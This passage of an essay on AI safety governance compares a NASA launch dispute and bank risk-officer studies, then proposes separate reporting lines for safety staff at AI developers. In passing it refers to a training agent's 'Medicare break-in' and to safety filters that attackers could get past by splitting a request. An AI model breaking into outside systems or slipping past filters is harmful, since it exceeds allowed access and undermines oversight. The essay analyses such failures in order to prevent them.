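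A dispute at NASA in 2006 showed that independence lets officials object to a decision but doesn't ensure that they prevail. Before the shuttle Discovery's launch that July, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their opposition because other pieces of foam might still break off. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, decided to launch. The two men didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

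The person in charge received a clear warning, overruled it under his own name, and gave reasons that outsiders could judge. The shuttle's safe return is weak evidence that he was right. If the chance of losing it had been 1 in 50, a terrible risk, it would still have come back 49 times out of 50. No comparable dispute at an AI company seems to be public.

### What happened at banks

Banks allow comparisons between many organisations. Three studies looked at their chief risk officers.

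*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, compares American banks' share returns and profitability during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which mostly meant less badly, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as directors' independence, didn't predict better results.

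In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 large American bank groups on the risk officer's standing from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, earned a salary closer to the chief executive's, or worked with an experienced and active risk committee on the board. They measured risk by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks that scored higher one year tended to have smaller falls the next.

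The third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), is less encouraging. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large American banks over the same period and looked at their use of new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of these derivatives. The researchers suggest that many officers saw their job as maximising returns for shareholders, and that traders watched their own behaviour less closely once an expert was watching it.

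That second explanation should worry anyone who favours separation, because researchers may stop asking whether a model is dangerous if they expect the safety department to ask. But the study measured the banks' holdings, not what the traders thought, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The three results are compatible. Pernell and her colleagues examined whether a bank had appointed an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli examined how much standing the officer and the risk committee had. An officer with a title and a modest salary might reassure traders without restraining them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives and still avoid the largest losses.

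All three studies are limited because the banks' reporting structures were not randomly assigned. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 30 are cautious and lose 20% of their value in a crisis, while 70 are reckless and lose 40%, whoever the risk officer reports to. If the officer reports to the board at 20 of the cautious banks and 10 of the reckless ones, those 30 banks lose about 27% on average and the other 70 lose about 37%. Reporting to the board appears to reduce losses by ten percentage points, but the difference arises only because cautious directors prefer that structure.

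Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing a bank with itself in other years, which controls for fixed differences in temperament between banks. The comparison can still mislead if a new chief executive strengthens the risk department and cuts risky lending in the same year. The bias can also run the other way, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first.

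These results may not apply to AI companies. Banks have long records of losses, regulators who inspect them and share prices that react within hours, while the worst harm an AI developer could cause may have no precedent. Share returns also measure only what shareholders gain or lose, so a bank could do well on that measure while ruining its borrowers, and an AI developer could do well while exposing hospitals to attack. There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical analysis.

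The bank studies therefore can't show how much safer OpenAI would be if Jain reported to the board. They do give reason to doubt that appointing someone is enough, or that a strong, independent risk officer must ruin the business. Banks with such officers did at least as well as the rest in the crisis.

### A mixed design

An AI developer can put safety engineers inside its research teams but keep the power to approve models outside those teams. The engineers would attend design meetings, read the logs and help build safeguards. The research head would be responsible for the risk and pay for repairs. But the safety executive would decide the engineers' pay, promotion and dismissal, and reviewers who had built neither the model nor its safeguards would advise her on whether to approve it.

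| Stage | Inside research | Outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | An embedded engineer helps choose data, rewards and internet access | Reviewers approve runs with open internet access or reduced safeguards |
| During training | The engineer or the research manager can pause the run | After a serious incident, the safety executive decides when it may restart |
| Before staff use the model | The team repairs known faults | Reviewers test the model and its safeguards |
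| Before release | The research head explains in writing why the model is safe enough | The safety executive accepts or refuses the risk |

The research head has to defend the model in a written explanation, under his own name, before the safety executive looks at it, so that he can't treat her approval as a substitute for his own judgement. This offers modest protection against the complacency that Pernell and her colleagues suspected among traders.

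Reviewers can't approve every experiment in a laboratory that runs thousands, so the first row covers only those that could reach the outside world or that lack normal protections. The training task behind the Medicare break-in would have met both conditions. A reviewer might have restricted the agent to reading a list of government websites, which would have made the task somewhat less realistic.

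For most purposes the safety executive should report to the chief executive, who has authority over the head of research and can settle a dispute over processors the same afternoon. A board committee meets too rarely to do that. But the committee should approve the safety executive's budget, and only it should be able to dismiss her. She should also meet the directors regularly without the chief executive, so that asking to see them doesn't seem hostile.

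In March, the engineer who found the fault in the filters would tell the research manager and the safety executive on the same day. The manager could argue that few attackers would think of splitting a request. If he and the safety executive still disagreed after two days, the chief executive would decide. To launch in April over her objection, the chief executive would have to give the board committee his reasons and hers in writing. The research manager could not keep the news to himself, but the people who understand the filters would still be in charge of them.

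The design has drawbacks. An engineer with two bosses may satisfy neither, and after a year with the same team she may think like its researchers. The safety executive could move engineers between teams every 18 months or so, though each would then need several weeks to learn a new system. A developer with 20 training teams would need perhaps 20 embedded engineers and eight reviewers, and the research head would much rather have those people working for him. A small company could embed one engineer and pay an outsider to review the releases.

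Even with a separate reporting line, the chief executive has the final say unless the board committee is willing to stop him, and no arrangement below the board can change that. But the separate line can make sure the committee knows about the disagreement.

A large developer could also test the separate line on its own teams. It could choose ten of its 20 teams by lot to start in January, with the other ten following in July. Until then, it would record how many days passed between someone first noticing a fault and anyone outside the team hearing about it. Twenty teams is a small sample, and the researchers would know they were in a trial. But chance would decide which teams got the separate line, whereas the banks chose it for themselves.
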